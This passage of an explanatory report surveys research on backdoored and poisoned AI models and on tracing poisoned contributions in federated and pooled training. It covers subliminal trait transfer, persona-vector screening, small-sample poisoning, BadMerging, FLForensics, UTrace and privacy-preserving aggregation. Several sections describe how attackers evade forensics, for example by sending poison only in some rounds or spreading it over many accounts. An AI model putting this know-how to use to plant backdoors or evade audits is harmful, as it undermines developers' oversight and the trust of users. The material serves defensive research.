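Copies of a deployed model meet this condition by design. Suppose one customer tells its copy to flatter everyone, and the developer later trains the shared model on that copy's spreadsheet work. The flattery could in principle spread through the spreadsheets, even though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them. This has not been observed in a deployed model, and the experiments differed from a real update. All of the student's new training data came from one teacher, and the student went through it ten times, while a real update mixes the work of many copies.

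Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can pass between models in this way, but that the result is sensitive to the exact set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of training with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Cloud and colleagues, however, reproduced it in a small digit classifier, which is some evidence that it isn't limited to language models.

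Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had.

Investigators have some ways to detect the hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probabilities that models with and without a trait assigned to the same text. On average, five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference. An investigator who already suspects a particular trait could look for those tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying the trait from the student's adapter, without access to the data. This method can show what the model learned, but not which copy supplied it.

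### Persona vectors

A persona vector makes it possible to screen data for a trait before training on them. It is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. To find it, researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtract the average activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

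*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked that a persona vector's effect on its trait doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. Adding the real vector to a model's activations changed the trait three to ten times as much as adding a random vector, or one computed after shuffling the labels for which answers had the trait.

To screen a training example, an auditor can compare its activations with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt:

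score = v · (activation for the example − activation for the model's own answer)

A high score predicts that training on the example will push the model toward the trait. Scoring needs no gradients or retraining, so it could run on every batch before the update. It also avoids the problem of the 150 sessions, since an example's score doesn't fall when many other examples resemble it.

There is good evidence that these directions matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small group of them shared by four unrelated subjects. Removing this group from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training produced rates of up to 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could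 predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards.

None of this shows that a flagged session caused a fault. A 2026 study by Vetter and colleagues linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate persona features, but Nautiyal notes that it established only a correlation. An auditor who relies on such scores should retrain the model without the flagged sessions before concluding that they caused the fault.

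The auditor also has to choose the trait beforehand, and nobody at Cursor would have thought to prepare a vector for deliberately broken tool calls. Even for a known trait, the standard procedure sometimes fails to produce a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered one such missing vector from a related model that had been fine-tuned differently.

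## Can a poisoned contribution be traced to whoever sent it?

Unlike the faults in Composer and ChatGPT, which nobody intended, a backdoor usually has a culprit who chose the trigger and sent the material that trained the model to respond to it. That person wants to stay hidden, so an investigator can't expect the contributions to look odd or to come from a single account. In experiments with small models, researchers have traced poisoned contributions to their senders quite accurately, but only after someone had found an output that the attack caused.

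### How little poison is enough

A few hundred poisoned documents can install a backdoor in a language model, even when they are mixed with millions of clean ones. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough to install it, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

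Fine-tuning, which is closer to how a deployed model learns from use, showed the same pattern. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

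An overseer can't rely on an alarm that goes off when one account supplies an unusually large share of the data. In a pool of 100,000 records, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.25%. An attacker who spreads them over 50 accounts sends five from each, as a light user might.

The figure of 250 isn't a threshold for every system. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and found that further clean training slowly weakened one of them. They didn't test whether any would survive realistic safety training, nor did they test training on rewards or averaged weight updates.

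### One bad model in a merge

Merging finished models gives an attacker only one chance, and that chance used to look poor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (*BadMerging*, 2024) merged six image classifiers, one of which contained a backdoor. The older backdoors they tested worked on at least 89% of triggered images before the merge and on fewer than 30% afterwards. The merge multiplies each task vector by a fairly small λ, often 0.3, which weakens the backdoor along with everything else in the vector.

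They then designed a backdoor to work whatever λ the person merging the models chooses. It succeeded on 96.7% to nearly 100% of triggered images, depending on the merging method and the dataset. With the simplest method, the merged model was 76.4% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The attack also worked on tasks that came from other contributors, with success rates of 89% or more. For example, the attacker might supply a classifier for everyday objects, and the merged model would then mistake a speed-limit sign carrying the trigger for a stop sign. An investigator who started from the failed task would wrongly suspect the contributor who supplied the road-sign model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, found that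 a different backdoor also spread to tasks whose own models were clean.

A better way to find the culprit is to leave out one model at a time. The investigator sets each model's λ to zero in turn, merges again and tests the result on the triggered image. With six models, this takes only six new merges, each of which is simple arithmetic. If two contributors may have colluded, the investigator also needs to try leaving out each of the 15 possible pairs.

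The bad output may not disappear completely when the poisoned model is left out. In *BadMerging*, the trigger worked on 11–52% of images even when nobody had trained a backdoor into the contribution. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, explain that such triggers exploit weaknesses already in the base model, which every contributor can inspect. The investigator should therefore look for a large drop in the trigger's success rate when one model is left out, not necessarily a drop to zero.

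Pawlak and colleagues describe a backdoor as a kind of task vector. If an attacker fine-tunes one model with the backdoor and another for the same task without it, the backdoor vector is

b = w(backdoored) − w(clean)

Adding more of b strengthens the attack, and subtracting it weakens the attack. A defender can't calculate the attacker's b, because the clean twin never leaves the attacker's computer. The researchers propose that the defender make a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract its vector in the hope that it overlaps with the unknown one. This lowered the success rate of the BadMerging attack from 84.0% to 66.8% on one dataset and from 27.3% to 20.7% on another. Against a stronger attack that packs several backdoors into one contribution, the success rate on the first dataset barely fell, from 99.99% to 99.83%.

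A defence from June 2026 does much better. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, train an extra model to resist the kinds of internal features that backdoors activate, then merge it into the suspect model. They also tested it against an attacker who knew how the defence worked:

| Defence | Attack success | Success of an attacker who adapts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
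| None | 98.42% | 99.96% | 63.62% |
| Subtracting a known backdoor vector | 64.18% | 80.06% | 42.85% |
| Merging in the extra model | 0.49% | 2.38% | 58.67% |

(The accuracy column is for the ordinary attack.)

Both defences clean the merged model without identifying which contributor poisoned it, so that contributor can join the next merge. The experiments used only image models, and Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether backdoor vectors work the same way in language models.

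### How FLForensics scores contributors

In federated learning, tracing a poisoned contribution by leaving out one contributor at a time would mean repeating the whole training run for each of them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLForensics, a method that avoids retraining. It starts from a bad output that somebody has already found, such as a photo of a dog that the model labels "bird" because of a small pattern in one corner.

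The server must have saved the shared weights and every contributor's update from some of the rounds. By default it saves every tenth round. FLForensics then gives each contributor i a score for how far their updates pushed the model toward the bad output:

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ · ∇L(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

- x is the bad input (the dog photo) and y is the wrong label ("bird").
- L is the loss, which gets smaller as the model becomes more confident that x is a y.
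- wₜ is the set of shared weights at the start of round t.
- gᵢ,ₜ is the update that contributor i sent in that round.
- αₜ is the size of the step the server took with the merged update.

The sum covers the saved rounds in which the contributor took part. The minus sign makes the score positive for updates that lowered the loss and so brought the model closer to calling the dog a bird. TracIn uses nearly the same calculation, but with the gradient of one training example instead of a contributor's whole update.

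Some honest contributors also get high scores. If somebody's photos are mostly of birds, their updates make the model more likely to answer "bird" for any picture, including the dog. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′ᵢ, using the same formula and label but an input without the trigger, which can be random pixels. The bird photographer's updates push the model toward "bird" on both inputs, while an attacker's do so mainly on the input with the trigger.

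Next, the program groups contributors with similar pairs of scores. It first divides each score by that score's range across all contributors, so that neither dominates. It then runs HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without requiring their number in advance and leaves isolated points as outliers. Any group with a positive average s is suspect.

To separate attackers from bird photographers, the program calculates a ratio for each suspect group:

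r = average s′ / average s

It flags the group if r is no higher than the same ratio for all the suspect groups pooled. It applies the same test to each outlier individually.

Suppose 20 attackers have average scores of s = 10 and s′ = 1, and 10 bird photographers have average scores of s = s′ = 8. The ratio s′/s is 0.1 for the attackers and 1 for the photographers. The pooled ratio is (20 × 1 + 10 × 8) / (20 × 10 + 10 × 8), or about 0.36, so the program flags the attackers and clears the photographers.

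Under this rule, the program will flag somebody whenever there is a suspect group, even if nobody attacked the model. The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group must be at or below it.

### The score in the three-copy example

Suppose copy C is the attacker in the three-copy example, and the unwanted behaviour is a value of w close to 12. A suitable loss is (w − 12)²/2, whose gradient is w − 12. With a step size of 1, the scores for the first two rounds are:

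| Round | w before | Gradient | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −12 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 2 | 2 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 50 |
| Total | | | −10 | −10 | 122 |

C stands out clearly. A and B have negative scores because in the second round they pulled w away from 12.

The server averages the three updates, so the average of the three scores, 34, estimates how far the loss fell. The actual drop was 31.5, from 72 to 40.5. The estimate is about 8% too high because the formula treats the loss as a straight line during each step, while the real curve flattens as w approaches 12. Larger steps would increase the error, since each step here adds half its square.

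In their experiments, Jia and colleagues scaled every update to a length of 1 so that differences in size wouldn't distort the scores. C would then score 12 + 10 = 22, while A and B would stay at −10. C would still rank first, but the average score would be 0.67, which no longer reflects the drop of 31.5. Scores calculated this way can rank the contributors but can't show how much of the damage each one did.

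C's score would also be 122 if C were an honest copy with a different job. The second score can't distinguish these cases because it relies on comparing ordinary inputs, and the model has no inputs.

### How often it gets the right people

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three kinds of attack on each of five datasets: three of small pictures (objects, clothes and handwritten digits), one of tweets, and one of fruit photos. By default there were 100 contributors (40 for the fruit), a fifth of them attackers, and everyone took part in every round.

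Across the 15 combinations, the program wrongly flagged 6 of 1,056 honest contributors and missed 3 of 264 attackers. These results are very good, but each combination relied on a single bad output that the researchers picked at random, and the models were small even by 2024 standards.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of object pictures, the program wrongly flagged nine or ten of the 80 honest contributors without the second score and none with it.

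The researchers also adapted two earlier forensic methods built for models trained in one place. Poison Forensics groups the training examples and rules out the groups that the model can approximately unlearn without changing the bad output. GAS compares the gradients of training examples with that of the bad output. The researchers gave both methods the contributors' raw data, which a federated server wouldn't have. Poison Forensics still flagged 10 to 18 honest contributors on CIFAR-10, although it made no mistakes in two of the 15 combinations. The method based on GAS missed 90% of the attackers in two of the three attacks on the clothing pictures.

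Detecting attackers during training was less reliable. FLDetector, which looks for contributors whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, classified 96% of contributors correctly in one attack on the digits dataset. In another attack, it misclassified every contributor on three of the datasets.

On CIFAR-10, FLForensics flagged three honest contributors with ten saved rounds and none with 50. The default of 150 rounds, or 15,000 updates, took only 15 GB because the models were small. At 2 GB per update, as in the earlier storage example, the same number of updates would take 30 TB.

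FLForensics can also work on pooled data if the program treats each training example as a contributor. In a test with 20,431 images, 10% of which carried the trigger, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones. Poison Forensics wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean images. This version of FLForensics might suit a product like Cursor's Tab. However, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of backdoors in code completion, points out that the federated methods typically need stored gradients, and developers of code completion models don't store them. A developer that had kept the data and the checkpoints could recalculate the gradients.

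### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about FLForensics can try to lower their score, for example by behaving honestly some of the time. Jia and colleagues tested this by giving each of 20 attackers a one-in-two chance of sending a poisoned update in each round. The backdoor worked on 54.5% of triggered images, and FLForensics missed two of the attackers. When the chance was one in five, the backdoor worked on 20% of the images and FLForensics missed seven.

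They conclude that attackers face a dilemma, since hiding from the program weakens the attack. That fairly describes the results, but how reassuring it is depends on the application. A backdoor that inserts a security hole into one program in five is still a serious problem, and an attacker can try again.

If attackers knew which rounds the server was saving, they could send honest updates in those rounds and poisoned ones in the others. The server can avoid this by picking the rounds at random and not announcing them.

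The program also needs the saved updates from the rounds when the poisoning happened. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several contributors at once. In one study, the backdoor still worked on 57.8–99.5% of triggered images, depending on the dataset, after 120 rounds with only honest contributors. A server that deletes its updates after 100 rounds can therefore lose the evidence while the backdoor still works.

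Researchers have only begun to study these attacks on larger models. *FedGraph* (2026) reports that backdoors remain highly effective when participants fine-tune a language model together, and that existing defences have clear limits. Honest updates differ widely because the participants have different data, while malicious updates resemble each other because the attackers share a goal. A filter that removes the updates furthest from the average could therefore remove honest participants and keep the attackers. *FedGraph* proposes using the pattern of similarities between updates instead. This defence works while the server is merging updates, so it complements forensics rather than replacing it.

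### When there was no attack

Most mistakes a model makes have nothing to do with poisoning, and FLForensics gives misleading results about them. Two of the attacks that Jia and colleagues tried had success rates of only 0.1% and 0%. In both cases the program flagged ten of the 80 honest contributors and none of the 20 attackers, because its rule for choosing between suspect groups picked the wrong people when there was no successful attack to trace.

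The researchers propose first checking whether the two scores are similar in every suspect group. If they are, the bad output probably has no trigger, and the investigation should stop. In a test, this check recognised 96% of 50 outputs caused by an attack and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

That check would still be too weak for routine use. Suppose users report 1,000 mistakes and an attack caused ten of them. The check would send nine or ten of those ten for investigation, along with about 20 ordinary errors. There would be no attacker to find in two thirds of the investigations, but investigators could still accuse someone.

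The share of attackers among the contributors also affects how many of those flagged are guilty. In the experiments, one contributor in five was an attacker, and about 98% of those flagged were guilty. If one in 1,000 were an attacker and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 15%. Jia and colleagues tested no share below 10%, arguing that the attacks don't work with so few attackers. That may be right for averaged updates, but the results on poisoned documents suggest that it isn't safe to assume for pooled data.

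FLForensics also works only when an attack aims for a specific wrong answer. When the researchers tested it on attackers who wanted to make a model worse at everything, it couldn't find them. It would be equally unsuitable for tracing flattery, because flattering answers have no single wrong label and the highest scores would probably go to the users who had most enjoyed being flattered.

The mathematical guarantees don't remove these doubts. Jia and colleagues prove that attackers score at least as high as honest contributors who have little data for the wrong label, and that s′ − s is no larger for an attacker than for anyone honest. But their definition of an attack requires each attacker's update to lower the loss on the bad input at least as much as any honest update would. The other main assumption is local linearity, meaning that the loss changes in a straight line over one contributor's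 full update. In the three-copy example, C's first update alone would move w from 0 to 6. If the loss changed in a straight line, it would be 0 there, but it is actually 18. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice, so the experiments are better evidence than the proofs.

These methods all require the server to see each contributor's update, which many federated systems deliberately prevent. *FedAttr* (2026) describes a way to identify contributors without that access, but it detects training on watermarked documents rather than poisoning.

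### One attacker with many accounts

An attacker can do more damage with several accounts than with one. Lian and colleagues trained image classifiers in 875 federated runs and found that adding attackers who used the same trigger raised the attack's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Earlier papers had credited much of this gain to splitting the trigger into pieces and giving each attacker one piece. None of the 19 earlier studies had compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole trigger. When Lian and colleagues made that comparison, they found that splitting mattered much less.

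Splitting may still make tracing harder. In models trained on the pieces, a single piece usually worked almost as well as the whole trigger (the median was 86% of the whole trigger's success rate), so each piece acted as a separate backdoor. An investigator who found one bad output might trace the account that supplied the piece behind it and miss the others.

Multiple accounts also defeat the most natural test, which is to remove one account's data and see whether the bad output goes away. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that in an idealised setting this test fails completely if the attacker copies the poison into two accounts. As with the 150 sessions, the bad output remains because either account is enough to cause it without the other.

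UTrace scores accounts by how closely the gradients of their training examples match the gradient of the bad output, so two accounts with the same poison can both score highly. Averaging the scores of all an account's examples can hide a few poisoned ones. If ten of an account's 1,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score about zero, the average is only 0.009. UTrace therefore uses only the most relevant examples from each account, and the average of the top ten would be 0.9. Rose and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on image, text and malware data and report that it works even when the attacker controls very little of the data.

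FLForensics has the opposite weakness. It looked for groups of at least seven contributors, and every test had at least eight attackers. A single attacker would probably show up as an outlier, which the rule can still flag, but the published tests don't show how well that works.

Neither method can show that one person controls several accounts. Twenty accounts may have similar scores because one attacker runs them all, or because twenty people work for the same company and use the same unusual software. Telling these two cases apart takes other evidence, such as when the accounts were created and where they connect from.

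### What it takes to blame someone

A high score means that a contributor's updates moved the model toward a bad output. It doesn't show that the contributor intended this or even knew about it. Jia and colleagues assume that some attackers may be genuine participants whose devices somebody has taken over. A hospital could also train in good faith on a public dataset that someone else had poisoned.

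An honest copy can pass on poison it got from the shared model. If the model has already learned a backdoor and a copy trains on its own answers, as some of OpenAI's models did when they picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, that copy's later updates may strengthen the backdoor. The original attacker may have left by then, so an investigator with records only from recent rounds would find the honest copy's high scores but no trace of the attacker.

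A user could also try to frame an honest contributor by searching for an input on which that contributor scores highly, then reporting it as suspicious. UTrace assumes that the people reporting bad outputs are honest, and Rose and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic commitments to guard against those who aren't. Jia and colleagues leave deliberately misleading reports to future work. An overseer can reduce the risk by checking in the logs that the deployed model gave the reported answer, and by repeating the analysis with several bad outputs reported by different people.

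Retraining without the suspects is again the strongest test of whether they caused the attack. Jia and colleagues did this for the CIFAR-10 attack in which their program had missed two attackers, and the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%. They don't report removing the same number of contributors at random for comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the drop came from removing the right people.

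Evidence of intent has to come from other records, such as the training data. Hundreds of images with the same small pattern and the same wrong label are hard to explain as an honest mistake. With pooled feedback, the developer may still have such records, but in federated learning they are on the suspect's own device, where an attacker can delete them before anyone asks for them. A valid signature on the update doesn't prove that the account's owner sent it, since a thief could have used the account's key.

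How much evidence an overseer needs depends on what they plan to do with it. A high score may be enough to set aside an account's contributions for a week, since this does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. Before naming a hospital or a customer as an attacker, the overseer should at least retrain the model without their contributions, look at the data they used, and give them a chance to check whether somebody broke into their systems.

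## Can contributions be audited when privacy protections hide them?

Many federated systems hide the individual updates that FLForensics needs, because a server can sometimes infer what data was on a phone from that phone's weight update. Hiding the updates protects honest users' privacy but also hides attackers. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and privacy.

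### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the updates without access to any single update. In one common form, each pair of copies shares a secret set of random numbers, called a mask. One copy adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the sum.

In the first round of the three-copy example, A and B have updates of 0 and C has an update of 6. Suppose A and B share a mask of 4, A and C share a mask of 7, and B and C share a mask of −3.

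| Copy | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4 + 7 | 11 |
| B | 0 | −4 − 3 | −7 |
| C | 6 | −7 + 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The sum is correct, so w moves to 2 as before. A's message is the largest even though A contributed nothing. The server would have received the same three numbers if A's update had been 6, C's had been 0 and their shared mask had been 1 instead of 7. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Every mask is then equally likely, so the messages reveal nothing about who contributed the 6.

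If C's battery dies before it sends anything, the masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 11 − 7 = 4 instead of 0. Phones therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, so the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover masks.

The masks also hide updates that no honest copy would send. C could send 6,000 instead of 6, and the server would see only an unusual total. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does nothing to stop malformed or hostile updates.

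### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a contributor from the finished model. The server caps the size of each update and adds random noise to the sum. If the cap is Δ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, one common measure of the privacy loss in a single round is

ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

A smaller ρ means stronger protection. In the three-copy example, a cap of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 3 give ρ = 4/18, or about 0.22. The cap shrinks C's update from 6 to 2, and the noise hides most of what is left. That much noise would ruin a model built from three copies, but with 6,500 phones it would typically change the average by only about 0.0005.

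Daly and colleagues report a total ρ of 0.215 over a full training run for the new English keyboard model that performed best in Google's live test, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. The new system can schedule each phone's data more evenly. Over 5,000 rounds, it used no phone's data more than three times, compared with up to eight times under the old system.

A total of 0.215 tightly limits what a lone attacker can do. With the usual bell-shaped noise, a fault that would appear in 1% of training runs without a given phone can appear in at most about 5% of runs with it. The same mathematics limits what an investigator can learn from the finished model alone. If they accept a 5% risk of accusing a phone that took no part, they have at most a 16% chance of detecting one that did.

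Both limits weaken quickly as more phones act together. If one attacker controls ten phones, the guarantee can't rule out that a fault with a 1% chance becomes almost certain. So if a fault returns nearly every time the developer trains the model, a group of phones or a badly designed reward is a more likely cause than any single phone.

In some forms of differential privacy, the server receives the original updates and adds the noise itself. It could keep those updates for FLForensics, but anyone who stole them would learn what the noise was meant to hide.

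### Size limits on hidden updates

A server can easily cap the size of an update it can see, but if a mask hides the update, the phone has to prove that the update is small enough. *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 systems that offer various kinds of proof. One of them, ACORN, attaches three zero-knowledge proofs to each masked update to show that the phone applied the mask correctly, that each number is within an allowed range, and that the update meets further limits, such as one on its overall length.

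For ResNet-20, a small image model, each contributor took about 76 seconds per round to produce the proofs, and the server took 0.29 seconds to check them. The proofs added 2 KB to the upload. For a small text model, producing the proofs took nearly four minutes.

Some protocols must abandon the round if a proof fails, so a single cheating phone can block everyone. One version of ACORN can continue without the cheating phones, but with 1,000 phones it needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages, and the server must wait for slow phones in each one. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduces this to three exchanges, with about 1.6 times as much computation on each phone. Its experiments assume that at most 5% of phones cheat, and its privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. The paper warns that nobody has proved ACORN secure against a dishonest server once the size checks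 are included, although Rizzini and colleagues list such a server among the threats ACORN covers.

With more than one server, a dishonest server could also invent a fault and blame it on an honest phone. *TAPAS* (2026), a design with two servers, has every phone sign what it sends. Two conflicting signed messages show that the phone cheated, and a server that can't produce the signature it accepted earlier is at fault. This identifies whoever broke the protocol, but an attacker can still poison the model while following the protocol.

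Size limits reduce the damage. *RoFL* (2021) found that they prevent many attacks but do little against those that exploit a model's tendency to memorise. *ByzSFL* (2025) also warns that they may not stop more sophisticated attacks.

### Proving that the server merged honestly

The server could also leave out some updates or slip in one of its own. Contributors can guard against this by publishing a commitment to each update, which fixes the update without revealing it. The Pedersen commitment, a standard type, is

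cᵢ = uᵢ · G + oᵢ · H

Here uᵢ is the update and oᵢ is a random number that the contributor keeps secret. G and H are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover uᵢ from cᵢ. Adding the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the updates. In the example, the commitments to 0, 0 and 6 add up to a commitment to 6, so the server couldn't pass off 9 as the total.

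Rizzini and colleagues sort what such systems can prove into seven claims. Four are that the contributor used the data it registered, trained as declared, kept its update within the limits and didn't resend an old one. The other three are that the server accepted the right updates, merged them correctly and gave everyone the same result. None of the 13 systems covers all seven claims. Ten address correct merging, six address training and only two address the data.

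The times below are per round and come from different models and computers, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| System | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Time to prove / to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | The server merged the submitted updates correctly | The contributors | 15 min / 7.5 min (ResNet-18) |
| V-FLEX | The server merged encrypted updates correctly | The chip maker and the holders of the decryption keys | 80 ms / 10 ms (small digit model) |
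| zkPPFL | Contributors trained as declared, and the merge was correct | Whoever set up the proof system | 50 s / 1.5 s for the training (price prediction) |
| Sentinel | Each device ran the declared training steps | The server and the chip maker | 1.5 s / 5.4 ms (MobileNetV3) |
| VerifiableFL | The data, the training and the merge match the declared procedure | The hardware maker and whoever audits the code | 866 s for the training, 5 s for the merge (GPT-2); checking time not given |

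Purely cryptographic proofs quickly come to require a lot of computation. For ResNet-50, a larger image model, zkFL took 55 minutes to prove each round. zkPPFL had to split the training of a tiny flower classifier into 90,000 pieces to prove it. VerifiableFL has the broadest coverage, but Rizzini and colleagues note that no ordinary hardware provides the kind of enclave it relies on.

A server may also need to prove that it followed its own rules for rejecting suspicious updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) developed such proofs for a filter that rejects updates pointing in an unusual direction. Outsiders can check that the server applied the filter and merged the remaining updates correctly, but they can't learn which updates it rejected or how many. This makes it harder for attackers to find out how unusual an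 update can be before it is rejected. The filter kept the average accuracy loss during attacks below 4%, and the proofs took minutes.

Unlike with secure aggregation, the server sees every update in this system. Contributors have to trust it with their privacy, but it could keep the updates for a later investigation. The proof doesn't show that the filter's decisions were right, and it would be valid even if the filter had rejected an honest copy with an unusual job.

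An update can carry valid proofs and still be poisoned. An attacker can register poisoned data, train on it as declared, send an update of normal size, and prove all three. Rizzini and colleagues make this point and add that none of the 13 systems fully deals with an attacker who creates many accounts.

### Trusted hardware with a public log

Google's new keyboard system avoids most of this cryptography by training inside sealed hardware. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for an access policy that contains the complete training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it. The key-management service releases keys only to software listed in that policy. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an earlier version of the design in which an independent non-profit ran the log, so Google couldn't quietly rewrite the log. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics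 Stack* (2024) describes a similar check in Meta's system for collecting statistics, in which each phone compares the fingerprint of the running program with that of the published source code.

These checks establish which programs could read the data. One still has to trust the chipmakers, whose protections researchers have repeatedly weakened. Somebody also has to read the published code, because a fingerprint doesn't show that a program does what its developer promised. The hardware didn't slow Google down, and training needed as few as 14 machines, although the models are tiny.

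A public log also has to be the same for everyone. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, note that a company could write to one log and show its users another, even if both passed every hardware check. Their system, CORDE, prevents this by tying each service to a single log with its own key. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) instead uses some of the phones as auditors, and the hardware merges a round only if it has their signatures. A dishonest server could defeat this by filling the audit group with fake phones.

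Google's design makes faults harder to investigate because the policy lists every program that may ever read the uploads. An attribution program has to be in the policy before the phones send their data, and nobody can add one after a fault appears.

The hardware also blocks reruns of rounds whose results it has already released, because several noisy versions of the same result would reveal more than a single version would. In Daly and colleagues' example, a program releases a checkpoint every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the end of any round between 200 and 205, but no earlier. An auditor therefore can't rerun round 150 to see what happened.

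Google can currently see which encrypted uploads each training round used, but not what they contain. An investigator could use this information to narrow down when a suspect's data entered the model. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this information too, because that would strengthen the privacy guarantee.

### Testing groups instead of individuals

A server can look at the sums of small groups of updates, which reveals less than seeing every update but more than seeing only the total. Xhemrishi and colleagues borrow this idea from medical testing, where a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests them together.

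Suppose five contributors are split into two overlapping groups, with 1, 2 and 4 in the first and 2, 3 and 5 in the second. The server learns each group's sum through secure aggregation and tests the resulting model. If only the first group fails, the second group clears contributor 2, so the culprit must be 1, 4 or both. If both groups fail, the culprit could be contributor 2 alone, or there could be at least one culprit in each group. When every group fails, the method flags everyone.

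Each contributor in this example hides among three people instead of five. Overlapping groups can reveal much more if the server chooses them badly. In the three-copy example, the sums for the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C are 0, 6 and 6. Adding the last two sums, subtracting the first and halving the result gives C's update exactly.

The method adds little overhead because the server needs to run the test only once. With five contributors and 30 rounds, the two groups add 6 uploads to the usual 150. In tests with 15 contributors, some of whom had deliberately mislabelled their images, the method reduced the attack's success much more than an earlier method that only limited the influence of unusual updates. It assumes that the server follows the rules and has a small set of test data.

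Xhemrishi and colleagues' standard test compares how well the groups' models perform on ordinary data, so it would probably miss a backdoor. But the method works with other tests. If the server had kept the group sums, it could wait for someone to report a bad output and then check which groups' models produce it.

### Records that stay sealed until an incident

Investigators can also run an attribution program on data that nobody can read and see only the program's results. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to do this. Several organisations split the training record between them using secret sharing, which works much like the masks. For example, three organisations could store the number 6 as 11, −7 and 2, holding one number each, so that none of them could read it alone. When somebody reports a bad output, the organisations calculate the attribution scores together without reassembling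 the record.

UTrace produces a ranking of the contributors and a list of those accused. It keeps the scores of individual examples secret because they could reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. UTrace relies on an attacker controlling only a minority of the organisations doing the calculation. Most of the experiments had ten contributors, so they don't show how well UTrace would work with millions of phones.

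UTrace records gradients from selected checkpoints, so contributors can delete their own data after training. To save space, it multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it, which roughly preserves the comparisons used to compute the scores. For a model with ten million weights, 100,000 examples and ten checkpoints, full gradients at 4 bytes per number would take 40 TB, while gradients compressed to 1,000 numbers each would take 4 GB.

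If an audit needs the original data, a dishonest contributor could supply a cleaned-up version. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that issues a cryptographic receipt linking the training data, the model and each prediction. A later audit can confirm that everyone has supplied what they originally used, and can identify anyone who tries to stop it by dropping out. Arc requires at least one of the parties doing the hidden calculation to be honest, and its receipt can't replace data that a contributor has deleted. Arc was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives tested, and its receipts were up to a million times smaller.

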